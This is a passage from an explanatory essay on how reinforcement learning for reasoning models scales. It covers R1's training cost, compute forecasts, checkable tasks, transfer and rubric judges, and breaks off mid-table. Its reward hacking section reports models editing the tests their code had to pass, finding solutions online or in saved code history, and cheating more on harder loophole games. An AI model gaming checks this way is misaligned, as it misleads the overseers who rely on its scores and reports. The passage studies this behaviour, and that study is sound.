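Amodei illustrates the steady gain with an invented example in which each tenfold increase in training cost adds 20 points on coding tasks. He writes that spending on the reinforcement learning stage was still "small for all players", and that going from $0.1 million to $1 million was enough for huge gains. That step adds $0.9 million to the cost, and the next three tenfold increases add $9 million, $90 million and $900 million. If the gain stays steady, each step brings about as many points as the one before. A company with billions to spend can pay for the early steps almost as fast as its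 engineers can carry them out. Todd estimated that R1's reinforcement learning cost about $1 million, and that the leading American companies could spend $1 billion, a thousand times as much, from money they had already raised.

Amodei called this moment a "crossover point", by which he meant that gains would come quickly and that several companies could build good reasoning models if they started from a strong pretrained one. He expected the second condition to last only until spending rose. Amodei had a stake in the argument, since he runs a company that sells such models and wrote the essay to defend American limits on chip exports to China. But Epoch AI made much the same case in early 2025. It contrasted R1's $1 million with the tens of millions that leading developers often spent on pretraining, and compared the situation to the years before AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol, when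 DeepMind's rapid scaling surprised most forecasters. It was more doubtful about the last premise and expected mathematics to advance well ahead of most economically valuable work.

The evidence for a steady gain from added compute is fairly good over short ranges and poor beyond them. Developers evidently expect to pay for their supply of problems. The Information reported in September 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on training environments over the following year, according to Barber and Denain in Epoch AI's newsletter.

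### Self-made data and untried improvements

Todd gives two more reasons to expect progress to continue for a long time. One is that reasoning models generate their own training data. A developer can give a model 100,000 mathematics problems, keep the correct solutions and train the next model on them. The next model can then solve harder problems, which provides more solutions to train on. Todd considers this data better than web text because it includes the whole chain of reasoning and a program has checked the answer.

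This loop works to some extent, as DeepSeek and Tang and colleagues both found when they fine-tuned models on correct solutions from their own reasoning models. But the loop produces only solutions, so somebody still has to supply the problems. Josh You of Epoch AI warned in May 2025 that developers might struggle to find, write or generate enough hard and varied problems to keep scaling.

Todd's other reason is that a new method leaves many improvements untried. R1 used nearly the simplest version of the method and still matched o1, so he inferred that a huge amount was left to try. He guessed that OpenAI was already doing more, such as rewarding individual steps and searching through many solutions. But if the simple version matches the elaborate one, the elaborations may not add much, and DeepSeek tried step scores and tree search without success.

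Later work supports Todd's general point better than it supports his examples. Khatri and colleagues found that replacing DAPO's training objective with either of two newer ones raised the performance ceiling by a large margin. They also compared two ways of dividing the work between chips. In the usual one, some chips generate a batch of attempts, and the model is then adjusted several times on that batch, which leaves hardware idle. In the other, called PipelineRL, the chips generate attempts continuously and switch to the updated model partway through. With PipelineRL, the ceiling stayed about the same, but the model approached it with much less compute.

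### What R1's reinforcement learning cost

R1 is the best check on whether spending on reinforcement learning really began so low, but published estimates of its share range from less than 4% to 20% of pretraining spending.

The 20% comes from Epoch AI, which worked from the first version of DeepSeek's paper. That version did not state how many problems and attempts went into each training step, so Epoch AI borrowed the numbers from DeepSeek's earlier work: 1,024 problems per step, with 64 attempts at each. It took 8,000 steps and an average of 4,000 tokens per attempt from the paper's charts. For each token, it counted 8 FLOP per active parameter, including an allowance for DeepSeek's unusually demanding attention mechanism. The result is

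8,000 × 1,024 × 64 × 4,000 × 37 billion × 8 ≈ 6 × 10²³ FLOP

or about a fifth of the 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP used for pretraining. Epoch AI called the number of attempts its biggest source of uncertainty and thought the total could easily be twice too high. The error turned out to be much larger. Going by the later version of *DeepSeek-R1*, R1-Zero made only about a hundredth of the 524 million attempts that Epoch AI had assumed.

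DeepSeek's later version also reports the cost of training. R1-Zero trained on 512 Nvidia H800 GPUs for about 198 hours, or 101,000 GPU-hours. Training R1 took another 41,000, and creating the fine-tuning examples took 5,000. At a rental price of $2 per GPU-hour, the total of 147,000 GPU-hours comes to $294,000. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), pretraining the base model took 2.66 million GPU-hours. R1-Zero's training took 3.8% as many GPU-hours. Khatri and colleagues give 3.75% because they round R1-Zero's total to 100,000. The figure in the book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) is about 5% because it includes all 147,000 GPU-hours.

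These hours rule out the earlier estimate. At the top speed Epoch AI assumed for an H800, 1.5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, 101,000 hours could supply at most 5.5 × 10²³ FLOP. No training run keeps its chips fully busy, and DeepSeek's pretraining reached about 23% of top speed.

| Basis | Amount | Compared with pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's estimate, early 2025 | 6 × 10²³ FLOP | 20% |
| GPU-hours for R1-Zero | 101,000 | 3.8% |
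| GPU-hours for R1-Zero and R1 together | 147,000 | 5.5% |
| FLOP for R1-Zero, every attempt at the length limit | 6 × 10²² | 2% |
| FLOP for R1-Zero, 4,000 tokens per attempt | 6 × 10²¹ | 0.2% |

The share is larger in hours than in FLOP because chips do less arithmetic per hour when a model is generating text one token at a time. R1-Zero's figures imply that the chips ran at between 1% and 11% of top speed. Epoch AI's 2026 analysis, *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, assumes 5% to 20% for reinforcement learning and 15% to 35% for pretraining. Hours are the better measure for the argument about spending, since developers pay for chips by the hour.

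So reinforcement learning did start small, and R1 is stronger evidence for this than Todd or Epoch AI knew. They had assumed it cost $1 million, over three times the $294,000 DeepSeek later reported. An increase from that figure to $1 billion would be 3,400-fold.

The $294,000 covers only the successful runs, not the experiments DeepSeek did beforehand on a smaller model and older chips. Epoch AI has found that final training runs account for a minority of the compute that OpenAI and two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, use for research and development. If each new scale of reinforcement learning needs many trial runs, a developer has less room to scale up than the cost of the final run suggests.

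R1 is also only a stand-in for o1. OpenAI has not published the compute behind o1, which was probably a larger model and so needed more compute per attempt. Epoch AI argued in May 2025 that o1 and o3 were probably not many orders of magnitude behind the largest training runs, because R1 and Nvidia's Llama-Nemotron Ultra had each used more than 10²³ FLOP for reinforcement learning. R1 no longer supports that conclusion. Llama-Nemotron's figure is based on its chips running at 30% of top speed, and at the 5% to 20% that Epoch AI now assumes, it would be 10²³ FLOP or less. OpenAI may therefore have had more room to scale than the analysis suggested.

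### How long catching up would take

Josh You calculated his growth rate from OpenAI's o3 launch chart, which shows o3 using ten times as much compute as o1, and the four months between the two releases. The presenters did not explain which kind of compute the axis measured. In his analysis for Epoch AI, Josh You concludes that it was almost certainly RL compute. The chart includes a version of o1 with a ten-thousandth of o3's compute that already scored about 25% on AIME, and a model could hardly have done that with so little total training compute.

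The largest training runs at the time used more than 10²⁶ FLOP. The Decoder's *Compute scaling drives reasoning model gains but cannot last forever* names Grok 3, from Elon Musk's company xAI, as one of them. Suppose that RL compute starts at 6 × 10²³ FLOP and grows tenfold every four months, while the largest runs start at 10²⁶ and grow fourfold a year. After t years, the two are equal when

6 × 10²³ × 10^(3t) = 10²⁶ × 4^t

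Total training compute starts at 10²⁶ FLOP and RL compute at 6 × 10²³, a ratio of 167, or 2.22 tenfold increases. The gap closes by 3 − 0.6 = 2.4 tenfold increases a year, so t is 2.22/2.4 = 0.93 years, or about 11 months. By then, RL compute has grown about 600-fold, to 3.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP. After that, it can grow only as fast as total training compute, so its growth drops from 3 tenfold increases a year to 0.6. If each tenfold increase adds 15 points, as on the AIME chart for o1 and o3, progress slows from 45 points a year to 9.

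The answer depends on the starting point and on the pace:

| RL compute at the start (FLOP) | Tenfold every 3 months | Every 4 months | Every 5 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 × 10²⁴ (o3, if o1 matched the old estimate for R1) | 4 months | 6 months | 8 months |
| 6 × 10²³ (the old estimate for R1) | 8 months | 11 months | 15 months |
| 6 × 10²² (upper limit for R1-Zero) | 11 months | 16 months | 22 months |
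| 6 × 10²¹ (R1-Zero with 4,000 tokens per attempt) | 15 months | 21 months | 28 months |

At the four-month pace, a tenfold error in the starting point moves the date by only five months, so the mistake about R1 had a limited effect on the forecast. The pace itself is less reliable, because it comes from a single pair of models. The time between two releases may also differ from the time between the training runs, and OpenAI had reportedly been working on reasoning models since 2023. The catch-up would come somewhat sooner in money than in FLOP, because reinforcement learning performs fewer operations per GPU-hour.

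You's own conclusion was cautious. He thought reinforcement learning might reach the scale of the largest training runs within a year if it kept growing at the o1-to-o3 rate, and that progress in reasoning models might then slow. He also thought it very likely that reasoning models could go beyond o3 in both scale and ability.

### What followed

Developers kept raising RL compute quickly. Khatri and colleagues describe a jump in RL compute from Grok 3 to Grok 4 (released by xAI in July 2025) similar to the one from o1 to o3. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) reports performance comparable to GPT-5's and attributes it to a more robust RL method and more compute for post-training, which is all training after pretraining. It also credits a large supply of synthetic tasks in which the model uses tools. A version given extra compute, DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, reached gold-medal standard at the 2025 international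 olympiads in mathematics and informatics. DeepSeek reported all these results itself.

Runs of R1's size soon became common in open research. The longest run by Khatri and colleagues took about as many GPU-hours as R1-Zero, on newer and faster chips. Olmo 3.1 Think, an open model with 32 billion parameters, had four weeks of reinforcement learning on 200 GPUs, according to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. That is about 134,000 GPU-hours, a third more than R1-Zero.

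Industry analysts at SemiAnalysis write that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o, so 18 months of improvement came from post-training and more RL compute alone. If this is right, it strongly supports the argument, because it rules out better pretraining as an explanation. But it is an outside account of a secretive company. Even if the base model stayed the same, OpenAI could have improved its algorithms and training problems during those 18 months, and nobody outside can separate the effect of those improvements from that of more compute.

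OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have not published the RL compute of their leading models, either in FLOP or as a share of the total. The public evidence for o3 is a ratio to o1, whose compute is unknown, and the comparison between Grok 4 and Grok 3 is also a ratio. Public figures are therefore not enough to confirm whether, or when, RL compute at the leading companies caught up with the compute of their largest training runs.

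The evidence from 2026 is indirect. *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026), an article by the digital agency Digital Applied, reports that Cursor, which makes a programming tool, disclosed spending more compute on reinforcement learning for its model Composer 1.5 than had gone into pretraining the base model. This followed a reported twentyfold increase in reinforcement learning on the same base model. That would fit the forecast only loosely, because exceeding the pretraining compute of a modest base model takes far less compute than exceeding that of a 10²⁶ FLOP run. The article also claims that post-training now exceeds pretraining at the leading laboratories, but one product from Cursor cannot establish that.

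*Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says* (Kantrowitz, 2026) quotes a manager at Scale AI, which supplies training data to companies including Meta and Google DeepMind. The manager said that more than half of Scale AI's training work involved reinforcement learning, up from probably less than a quarter six months earlier. These figures are shares of one supplier's work, not of compute, but they suggest that its customers' priorities changed fast.

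The corrected cost of R1 also changes when we should expect a slowdown. If we count from R1's release in January 2025, the catch-up comes in December 2025 with the original starting point, but between May and October 2026 with the lower figures for R1-Zero. If the lower figures are more accurate, the forecast predicts continued fast progress up to the middle of 2026, so such progress is not evidence against it.

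### Why progress might not slow with compute

Growth in compute has to slow down eventually, but progress also depends on how well developers use it. Josh You's analysis for Epoch AI raises the possibility that most of the progress in reasoning models has come from better data and algorithms, in which case it could continue after the growth in compute slows. But if compute contributed little, then the argument for steep progress is wrong to say that progress was steep because the early tenfold increases in compute were cheap.

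Amodei's essay helps estimate the size of the effect by describing each improvement in method as a compute multiplier. A multiplier of 2 gives a developer the same result for half the cost. According to Amodei, leading companies regularly find small multipliers of about 1.2, sometimes find medium ones of about 2 and occasionally find one of about 10. He guessed that costs were falling by a factor of about four a year in total. If reinforcement learning improved at that rate, better methods would add 0.6 tenfold increases a year both before and after the catch-up. The effective rate would then fall from 3.6 to 1.2, so progress would slow by a factor of three instead of five.

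That guess covers AI training in general and seems to include cheaper hardware, which lowers the price of a FLOP without making it more productive. Reinforcement learning may have improved faster than average because it is newer. In its 2026 reply to Ord, Epoch AI says reinforcement learning has probably become much more compute-efficient since o1 and o3.

Better base models could help too, since they tend to learn faster and reach a higher maximum performance. Base models improved little for some time. Ord, in his paper for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, notes that GPT-4.5 used ten times as much pretraining as its predecessor and that OpenAI then quietly retired it. SemiAnalysis reports that OpenAI has since solved its problems with pretraining, so its newer models could benefit from both stages of training. But a larger model needs more compute for every attempt. A model 3.2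 times as large needs 3.2 times as much compute for the same number of attempts of the same length, which is about ten months of growth if a developer's compute grows fourfold a year.

Growth of 0.6 tenfold increases a year is slow by past standards. By Ord's account, OpenAI increased pretraining compute a millionfold between GPT-1 in 2018 and GPT-4 in 2023, or about 1.2 tenfold increases a year. A developer could keep RL compute growing faster for a little longer by giving it more of the budget. Raising its share of training compute from a half to nine tenths would be worth about five months of growth, and could happen only once. A developer could also take compute from its experiments, which use more than the final training runs do, but it relies on those experiments to find better methods.

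## Checkable problems and transfer to other work

The argument for steep progress assumes that developers can find enough suitable training problems, and that training on them improves work people value. Most of the experiments so far used mathematics or programming, where a program can check the answer. Most paid work is harder to check, so the argument requires either a way to score that work or evidence that skills learned on checkable problems carry over to it.

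### What makes a task checkable

A task is checkable if a program can score an attempt cheaply, soon after it ends, and accurately enough to separate good work from bad. Cost and delay matter because training needs many scores, about 5.3 million in R1-Zero's run.

Competition problems are easy to check. A program can instantly compare an answer to an AIME problem with the known one, and a random guess is right once in a thousand tries. The main weakness of this check is that flawed reasoning sometimes leads to the right number.

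A software change with tests comes close to being fully checkable. The tests take seconds to hours to run, and a program almost never passes a full set by luck. But tests cover only the cases their author thought of. A researcher told Barber and Denain, who interviewed people in the industry, that many solutions may pass the same tests even though some are better designed.

A legal memo is only partly checkable. A program can confirm that every cited case exists, but not that the memo weighs the cases sensibly. Competent lawyers may disagree about that. Even the outcome in court wouldn't show whether the memo weighed them well, because it also depends on the facts, the judge and the other side.

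A long-range climate forecast has the opposite problem, and is the least checkable of the four for training purposes. A program could instantly compare a prediction of the average global temperature in 2050 with the actual figure, but not before 2050. If the forecast is a probability, one outcome reveals little about whether the probability was sound. Developers could use past decades instead, but the model's pretraining data may include what happened.

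### Where the problems come from

Outside mathematics, a model usually needs both a problem and an environment to work in. The environment determines what actions the model can take and what happens after each one. Each task then adds an instruction and a grader, which is a program or model that scores the result.

Developers can turn existing software into environments. They take a program's code from a point when some tests failed, tell the model to fix the fault, and run the tests again. For office work, suppliers build replicas of websites and applications. In a replica of Excel, the task might be to make a pivot table of revenue by region, which the grader would compare with a reference table. One replica can support hundreds of tasks, while a coding environment often supports only one.

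Barber and Denain gathered information from 18 people at environment suppliers and AI developers. Most put the price of a task between $200 and $2,000, with rare, complex software tasks reaching $20,000. A simple website replica costs about $20,000 and a faithful copy of a product like Slack about $300,000. Exclusive rights multiply the price by four or five.

At $200 to $2,000 each, the $1 billion that Anthropic reportedly discussed spending would buy between 500,000 and 5 million tasks. R1-Zero trained on at most 333,000 problems. So money alone doesn't impose a tight limit, especially as OpenAI is projected to spend about $19 billion on compute for research and development in 2026. The people interviewed complained more about quality. Suppliers can find experts but struggle to manage them, verify their work and make sure they don't get a language model to write the tasks. One researcher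 said that many website replicas were too buggy to be useful.

Several interviewees wanted the model to succeed on at least 2% to 3% of its attempts at a task, to keep tasks within its reach. At a 2% success rate, 64 attempts have a 73% chance of producing at least one success. If the model never succeeds, the task may be impossible, so a supplier needs another person to solve it without seeing the answer. A developer might discard a task once the model succeeds about 70% of the time.

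This selection can make training look less demanding than it is. Alibaba used fewer than 4,000 questions in one stage of Qwen3's reinforcement learning, according to Patel and AJ's *Scaling Reinforcement Learning* (SemiAnalysis, 2025). Each question had to be new to the model and as hard as possible while still within its reach, and together they had to cover many subjects. Finding such questions takes extensive filtering and repeated runs of the model. Alibaba then trained the model in more than 20 domains but did not publish how many questions it used there. Preparing questions also gets more expensive as models overtake specialists, as *CPMobius* (2026) points out, because fewer people can supply reliable answers.

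### The case for expensive tasks

Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, argue that developers should pay much more for each task. Their company, Mechanize, builds training environments, so it would profit if developers agreed.

They value computing power at the price xAI charged for Grok 4's output, $15 per million tokens. If an attempt takes 500,000 tokens and the model makes 64 attempts, the compute for one task costs

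500,000 × 64 × $15 / 1,000,000 = $480

Using the task in five training runs brings the total to $2,400. They reason that a developer who pays only $100 for the task risks wasting far more than that in compute. In August 2025, they predicted that developers would pay a few thousand dollars per task within about a year.

The prices that Barber and Denain heard in 2026 are mostly lower. The calculation also uses R1's 64 attempts per problem. With R1-Zero's 16, the total falls to $600. The calculation shows how much compute a bad task can waste, but only a training experiment could show whether one $2,000 task teaches a model more than twenty $100 tasks.

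### Problems that a model sets for itself

Having the model write its own problems would take the least human work. *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) had one model set coding puzzles and solve them. Each puzzle consists of a program, an input and the resulting output. The model has to work out the output from the other two parts, find an input that would make the program produce a given output, or write a program that fits examples of inputs and outputs. A Python interpreter runs the programs and checks the answers, so nobody has to write problems or solutions.

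The model also earns a reward for setting puzzles that are hard but not impossible for it. The reward is 1 − s, where s is the share of its attempts that solve the puzzle, except that a puzzle it never solves earns nothing. A puzzle it solves in one of eight attempts earns 0.875, and one it solves in seven of eight earns 0.125.

Zhao and colleagues trained two Qwen models with 7 billion parameters this way. The models practised only on code, but their average mathematics scores rose by 10.9 and 15.2 points. Across mathematics and coding, the method scored 1.8 points higher than earlier models trained on problems chosen by people. Larger models gained more, with coding models of 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters improving by 5.7, 10.2 and 13.2 points. The mathematics results should be treated with some caution, because Qwen models have improved at mathematics even when trained on random rewards.

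Code suits this method because running a program settles what it does. According to *Hallucination Self-Play* (2026), most work on self-set problems still concerns code and mathematics. *Explorer-Zero* (Liu, Belli and colleagues, 2026) extended the idea to longer tasks in simulated households, science experiments and everyday apps. One model explores the simulation, chooses a task and carries it out, and the program saves the final state. A second model then begins from the same starting point and passes if it reaches a matching state. The task must be possible because the first model has already done it.

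In the app simulation, AppWorld, a 30-billion-parameter model trained on tasks it set itself completed 59.7% of the test tasks. Training on human-written tasks gave 62.7%, and the next-best method without human-written tasks gave about 52%. Training on self-set tasks first and then on human-written ones also improved the final results. This is good evidence that a model can do much of the work of writing tasks, which took people five months for AppWorld. But people had built the simulation, and the method can't create a realistic law firm or hospital for a model to practise in.

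Methods that use no outside data can also fail. *CPMobius* mentions training collapse and repetitive output, and *G-Zero* (2026) calls careful filtering essential when a model learns from text it wrote.

### Why long tasks yield fewer scores

The work that developers most want to automate takes people hours or days. Suppose a model writes 50 tokens per second, a developer can afford 7.2 billion tokens of attempts, and each attempt gets one score at the end:

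| | 2-minute attempts | 4-hour attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens per attempt | 6,000 | 720,000 |
| Scores | 1.2 million | 10,000 |
| Problems, with 16 attempts each | 75,000 | 625 |
| Time for 650 rounds in sequence | 22 hours | 108 days |

The long task yields 120 times fewer scores for the same number of tokens. The difference in compute is even larger, because the model has to process more earlier text for each new token in a long attempt. More chips can't remove the delay in the last row, because each round needs the model that the previous round produced. R1-Zero had 650 rounds. That many rounds would take 18 days at 40 minutes per attempt, which is roughly the time OpenAI reports for GPT-6 Astra on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use. Updating the model partway through attempts, as PipelineRL does, would shorten the wait, but those attempts would come partly from an outdated model.

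Models also fail more often on long tasks. If a model has a 50% chance of working for an hour without a fatal error, it has a 6% chance of working for four hours without one. A group of 16 attempts then has a 64% chance of containing a success, so the model would learn from only about 400 of the 625 problems. Patel and AJ add that the simulated computers and browsers have to run reliably for hours, and every crash wastes an attempt.

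Partial credit helps the model learn from failed attempts. Liu and colleagues have the first model mark subtasks as it completes them, and the reward for a failed attempt is the share of subtasks it completed. If all 16 attempts in a group failed, the model would learn nothing under pass-or-fail scoring. With partial credit, if each attempt is equally likely to have completed none, one or two subtasks, the chance that all 16 earn the same reward is only about one in 14 million. But the environment must make the subtasks checkable, and each attempt still takes just as long.

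### What mathematics training does to other abilities

Developers wouldn't need a training environment for every occupation if training on checkable problems improved everything else. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, tested more than 20 open reasoning models and found that most of those that did well in mathematics had not improved in other areas. Gains carried over better in models trained by reinforcement learning than in models trained to imitate written solutions.

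The models differed in many ways, so Huan and colleagues also ran a controlled experiment. They trained Qwen3-14B-Base on one set of mathematics problems, once by reinforcement learning and once by imitating a larger Qwen model's solutions:

| Average score on four tests (%) | Before training | Imitation | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 27.7 | 49.8 | 53.8 |
| Other reasoning | 30.2 | 45.3 | 51.0 |
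| Conversation, instructions and similar | 45.7 | 21.1 | 53.2 |

(The paper prints an average of 60.0 for reinforcement learning on other reasoning, but the four scores it lists average 51.0.)

The second row is weaker evidence of broad transfer than it appears, because much of the gain comes from ACPBench, a planning test on which the base model scored only 10.7% and the trained model 65.4%. Cheng and colleagues started from the same base model and measured 54.3% before any training, so the base model in the first study had probably failed to give answers in a form that the grader could read. This difference affects the index that Huan and colleagues use to measure transfer, which is the average relative gain on other tests divided by the average relative gain in mathematics. The index for other reasoning is about 80%, but it would be about 14% with the ACPBench scores from Cheng and colleagues.

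Cheng and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B-Base and Gemma-3-12B-IT on identical mathematics problems, taken from the earlier study. On 8 of 14 tests outside mathematics, the two models moved in opposite directions, though some of the changes were tiny. Larger ones include:

| Test | Qwen (%) | Gemma (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 42.4 → 47.3 | 38.1 → 35.9 |
| ACPBench (planning) | 54.3 → 66.1 | 69.3 → 65.0 |
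| ToolUse | 30.9 → 22.7 | 43.3 → 52.6 |
| MC-TACO (common sense about time) | 50.0 → 63.5 | 76.5 → 68.1 |
| CoQA (questions in conversation) | 11.8 → 53.6 | 52.3 → 78.6 |
| IF-Eval (following instructions) | 66.2 → 59.6 | 69.3 → 68.1 |

Qwen improved on 8 of the 14 tests and Gemma on only 4. Both got worse at refusing harmful requests. The models differed in more than family, because Gemma had already been trained to follow instructions and Qwen had not. Gemma also gained only 2 to 4 points on MATH-500 and the two AIME exams, so it had less new skill to transfer.

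Two studies got conflicting results even though they trained the same base model on the same mathematics problems. Huan and colleagues found that scores rose slightly on IF-Eval and by 5 points on HaluEval, a test of recognising invented claims. Cheng and colleagues found that scores fell by about 7 points on both. The studies used different training and test settings, which evidently mattered as much as any general effect of training on mathematics.

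Both studies found that imitation does more damage than reinforcement learning. In the later study, training Qwen to imitate solutions cut its IF-Eval score to 22.0%. Reinforcement learning trains the model on text it already tends to write, so it changes the model's other behavior less.

The copy of Qwen that also trained on programming problems scored 46.2% on the 2024 AIME, compared with 33.1% after mathematics alone, so coding practice may have helped with mathematics. But its ToolUse and IF-Eval scores fell a little further. Training on mathematics can help a model with related kinds of reasoning, but it may not improve other work and can make it worse.

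The market for training environments seems to reflect limited transfer. One environment supplier told Barber and Denain that mathematics tasks are easy to make but transfer less well than others, and several expected demand to grow for tasks based on office work, such as filing expense reports and updating customer records. If transfer were strong, developers would have less reason to pay for practice in each of these tasks.

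### Written criteria and judging models

To train on work without a single right answer, developers can give a judging model a list of written criteria, often called a rubric. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, calculate the reward as

R = (weights of the merits present + weights of the faults avoided) / (sum of all weights)

A rubric for a legal memo might give 3 points for naming the governing statute, 2 for stating the other side's best argument and 5 for citing no invented cases. A memo that names the statute and cites no invented cases but ignores the other side's argument earns (3 + 5)/10 = 0.8. A blank page earns 0.5 because it cites no invented cases, which shows that scores depend heavily on the choice of criteria and weights.

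Developers already use this approach. According to Patel and AJ, OpenAI used rubrics and a judging model to train o1's safety behaviour, and Alibaba used judging models for Qwen3. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) cites an experiment in which combining rubrics with checkable answers worked better than either alone.

Mahmoud and colleagues tested how far such gains can be trusted. They work at Scale AI, which sells training data, though their results do not especially favor the method. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on medical and scientific questions, using either a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) or a stronger one (GPT-OSS-120B). Three leading models from different companies then marked the same answers against the same criteria, but their marks were not used in training.

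With the weak judge, the training score rose sharply while the panel's score improved much less and levelled off. Every 25 steps, the researchers measured the share of criteria newly marked as met by the judge that all three panel members rejected. With the weak judge, this share rose during training from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the stronger judge, it stayed between 15% and 28%. A common error was to accept an answer that met only half of a two-part criterion.

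Results were similar on HealthBench, a separate medical test. The model trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the model trained with the stronger judge was still improving when training ended.

A better judge could not make up for gaps in the rubric. A panel of strong judge models rated the model trained with the stronger judge above the original when using the criteria, but below it when comparing overall quality without them. Training had made answers more complete, which the criteria rewarded, but less accurate, less relevant and more long-winded. The panel makes mistakes too, but it agreed with human graders about as well as they agree with one another. Rubrics can therefore extend reinforcement learning to medicine or law, but with much less reliable rewards than in mathematics.

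### Reward hacking

Reward hacking means scoring well by exploiting a fault in the scoring rule. It led DeepSeek to limit its use of judging models for R1. Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes edited the tests that its code was supposed to pass. People who spoke to Barber and Denain described models that looked up a solution online or found the corrected code in later versions saved in the program's history. Most of them considered resistance to reward hacking the most important quality of an environment.

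A scoring rule covers the cases its designer thought of. A stronger model can find more of the cases the designer missed, because it can understand more of the environment, carry out longer plans and try more unusual approaches. Training then makes a successful trick more common, even if it is rare at first. Suppose a model tries to solve a hard problem honestly in 99% of attempts and succeeds in 10% of those. In the other 1%, it uses a trick that always works. The average reward is 0.99 × 0.1 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.109, with a standard deviation of 0.31. Under GRPO, an attempt with the trick gets an advantage of +2.9, while an honest attempt gets −0.03 on average, so the model uses the trick more often and works honestly slightly less often.

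The measured gain then combines real improvement with better exploitation, and researchers can't separate the two from the score alone. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) gives a simple example. The model has to replace each of six digits with a pair of digits, which gives a 12-digit answer, but the checker looks only at the last pair, so an answer with only that pair right earns as much as a perfect one. Each digit of the answer is either 1 or 2, so a random guess satisfies the checker once in four tries and is entirely correct once in 4,096. To measure what the model has learned, researchers need a second check that wasn't used in training.

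More capable models sometimes cheat less. *SpecBench* (2026) gave coding models a set of visible tests and kept others hidden. Nearly all the models did well on the visible tests, but stronger models had a smaller gap between their visible and hidden scores, though none closed it completely. The strongest models were better at working out what the program was meant to do, so they needed fewer shortcuts.

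However, *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) tested five models in text games with deliberate loopholes and found that most cheated more as the games got harder. Telling the models to obey the rules reduced the cheating but did not end it. Developers keep replacing solved problems with harder ones, so models may not take fewer shortcuts in training as they become more skilled. But Patel and AJ report that Anthropic greatly reduced reward hacking in Claude 4 with better environments, clearer rewards and monitoring. Cheating can distort time-horizon measurements as well as training scores.

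### AI research as a checkable field

Even if transfer is weak, optimists can expect broad progress because some AI research is checkable. Patel and AJ point to compilers, memory management and the small programs that run calculations on AI chips. A grader can confirm that a new version gives the same output as the old one and measure how much faster it runs. Developers can train models on this work, and the savings would help them train the next model. Better models also make better judges, which improves the rewards for less checkable work. On this view, skill in one narrow field would speed up progress in all the others.

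But developers also have to decide which experiments are worth running, and whether a result from a small model will hold for a large one. Checking the latter with a full-scale training run can take weeks, so this kind of research is a long task with very few scores. Patel and AJ acknowledge that access to compute limits AI development too, and faster programming removes only part of that limit.

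Sceptics such as Ord reply that this training improves models deeply but narrowly, which leaves their abilities uneven. They may be uneven even within a single task. Patel and AJ suspect that o3 often invented facts because its training rewarded correct outcomes even when the reasoning behind them was poor.

Recent results give both sides some support. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0 and took about 40 minutes per task, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% and took about 75 minutes. Computer use is improving along with mathematics and coding, but OpenAI's figures can't show whether transfer or direct practice caused the improvement. In November 2026, Epoch AI tested six models, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on real tasks from its own staff's work. According to the summary in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, none met the standard it expects of an employee, not even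 the two with the highest scores on its index of AI capabilities. Epoch AI's staff do research on AI, so the result is evidence against the claim that models can already do such work unaided. A model that falls short of that standard could still save researchers a lot of time.

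## Whether progress has sped up since reasoning models arrived

The scores of leading models have risen quickly since 2024, but they were already rising before then. "Steep" progress can describe several patterns, and each would lead us to expect something different over the next few years.

### A jump, a faster rate or a rising rate

Reasoning training might raise performance once, after which models improve at the old pace. It might permanently move them to a faster but steady pace. Or the pace might keep rising, for example because each generation of models helps developers build the next one.

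Suppose that models used to gain 6 points a year on some index. After the change, they either jump by 5 points and carry on as before, or gain 14 points every year, or gain 10 points in the first year and 50% more in each year that follows:

| Years after the change | No change | Single jump | Lasting faster rate | Rising rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 11 | 14 | 10 |
| 2 | 12 | 17 | 28 | 25 |
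| 3 | 18 | 23 | 42 | 48 |

A typical index score is uncertain by 2 or 3 points either way, so one year of data could hardly distinguish the three patterns. Two years of data, about as long as reasoning models have existed, are enough to rule out a single jump, but the faster rate and the rising rate still differ by only 3 points. Distinguishing those two requires a longer record on a single scale with no maximum, and it helps if developers keep releasing non-reasoning models for comparison.

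The combined revenue of several companies can also grow faster without any one company's growth speeding up. Todd found in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. OpenAI had been growing 3- to 4-fold a year and Anthropic about 10-fold, so growth in the total sped up as Anthropic became a larger part of it.

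### How METR measures time horizons

METR collects tasks, mostly in software engineering and AI research, and measures or estimates how long a skilled person needs for each. A model then attempts them, and METR fits an S-shaped curve to its success rate, which can be written as

P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

P(t) is the chance that the model completes a task that takes a person time t. The time horizon h is the task length at which that chance is 50%, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer.

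Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes but an 80% horizon of only 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. Those two values imply a β of about 0.58. Despite its 50% horizon of nearly five hours, the model would then complete only 72% of tasks that take a person one hour. It would complete 43% of eight-hour tasks and 28% of 24-hour tasks.

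In January 2026, METR (2026) published estimates from a revised set of 228 tasks. The growth rate depends heavily on where the fit begins:

| Models included | Doubling time (days) | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
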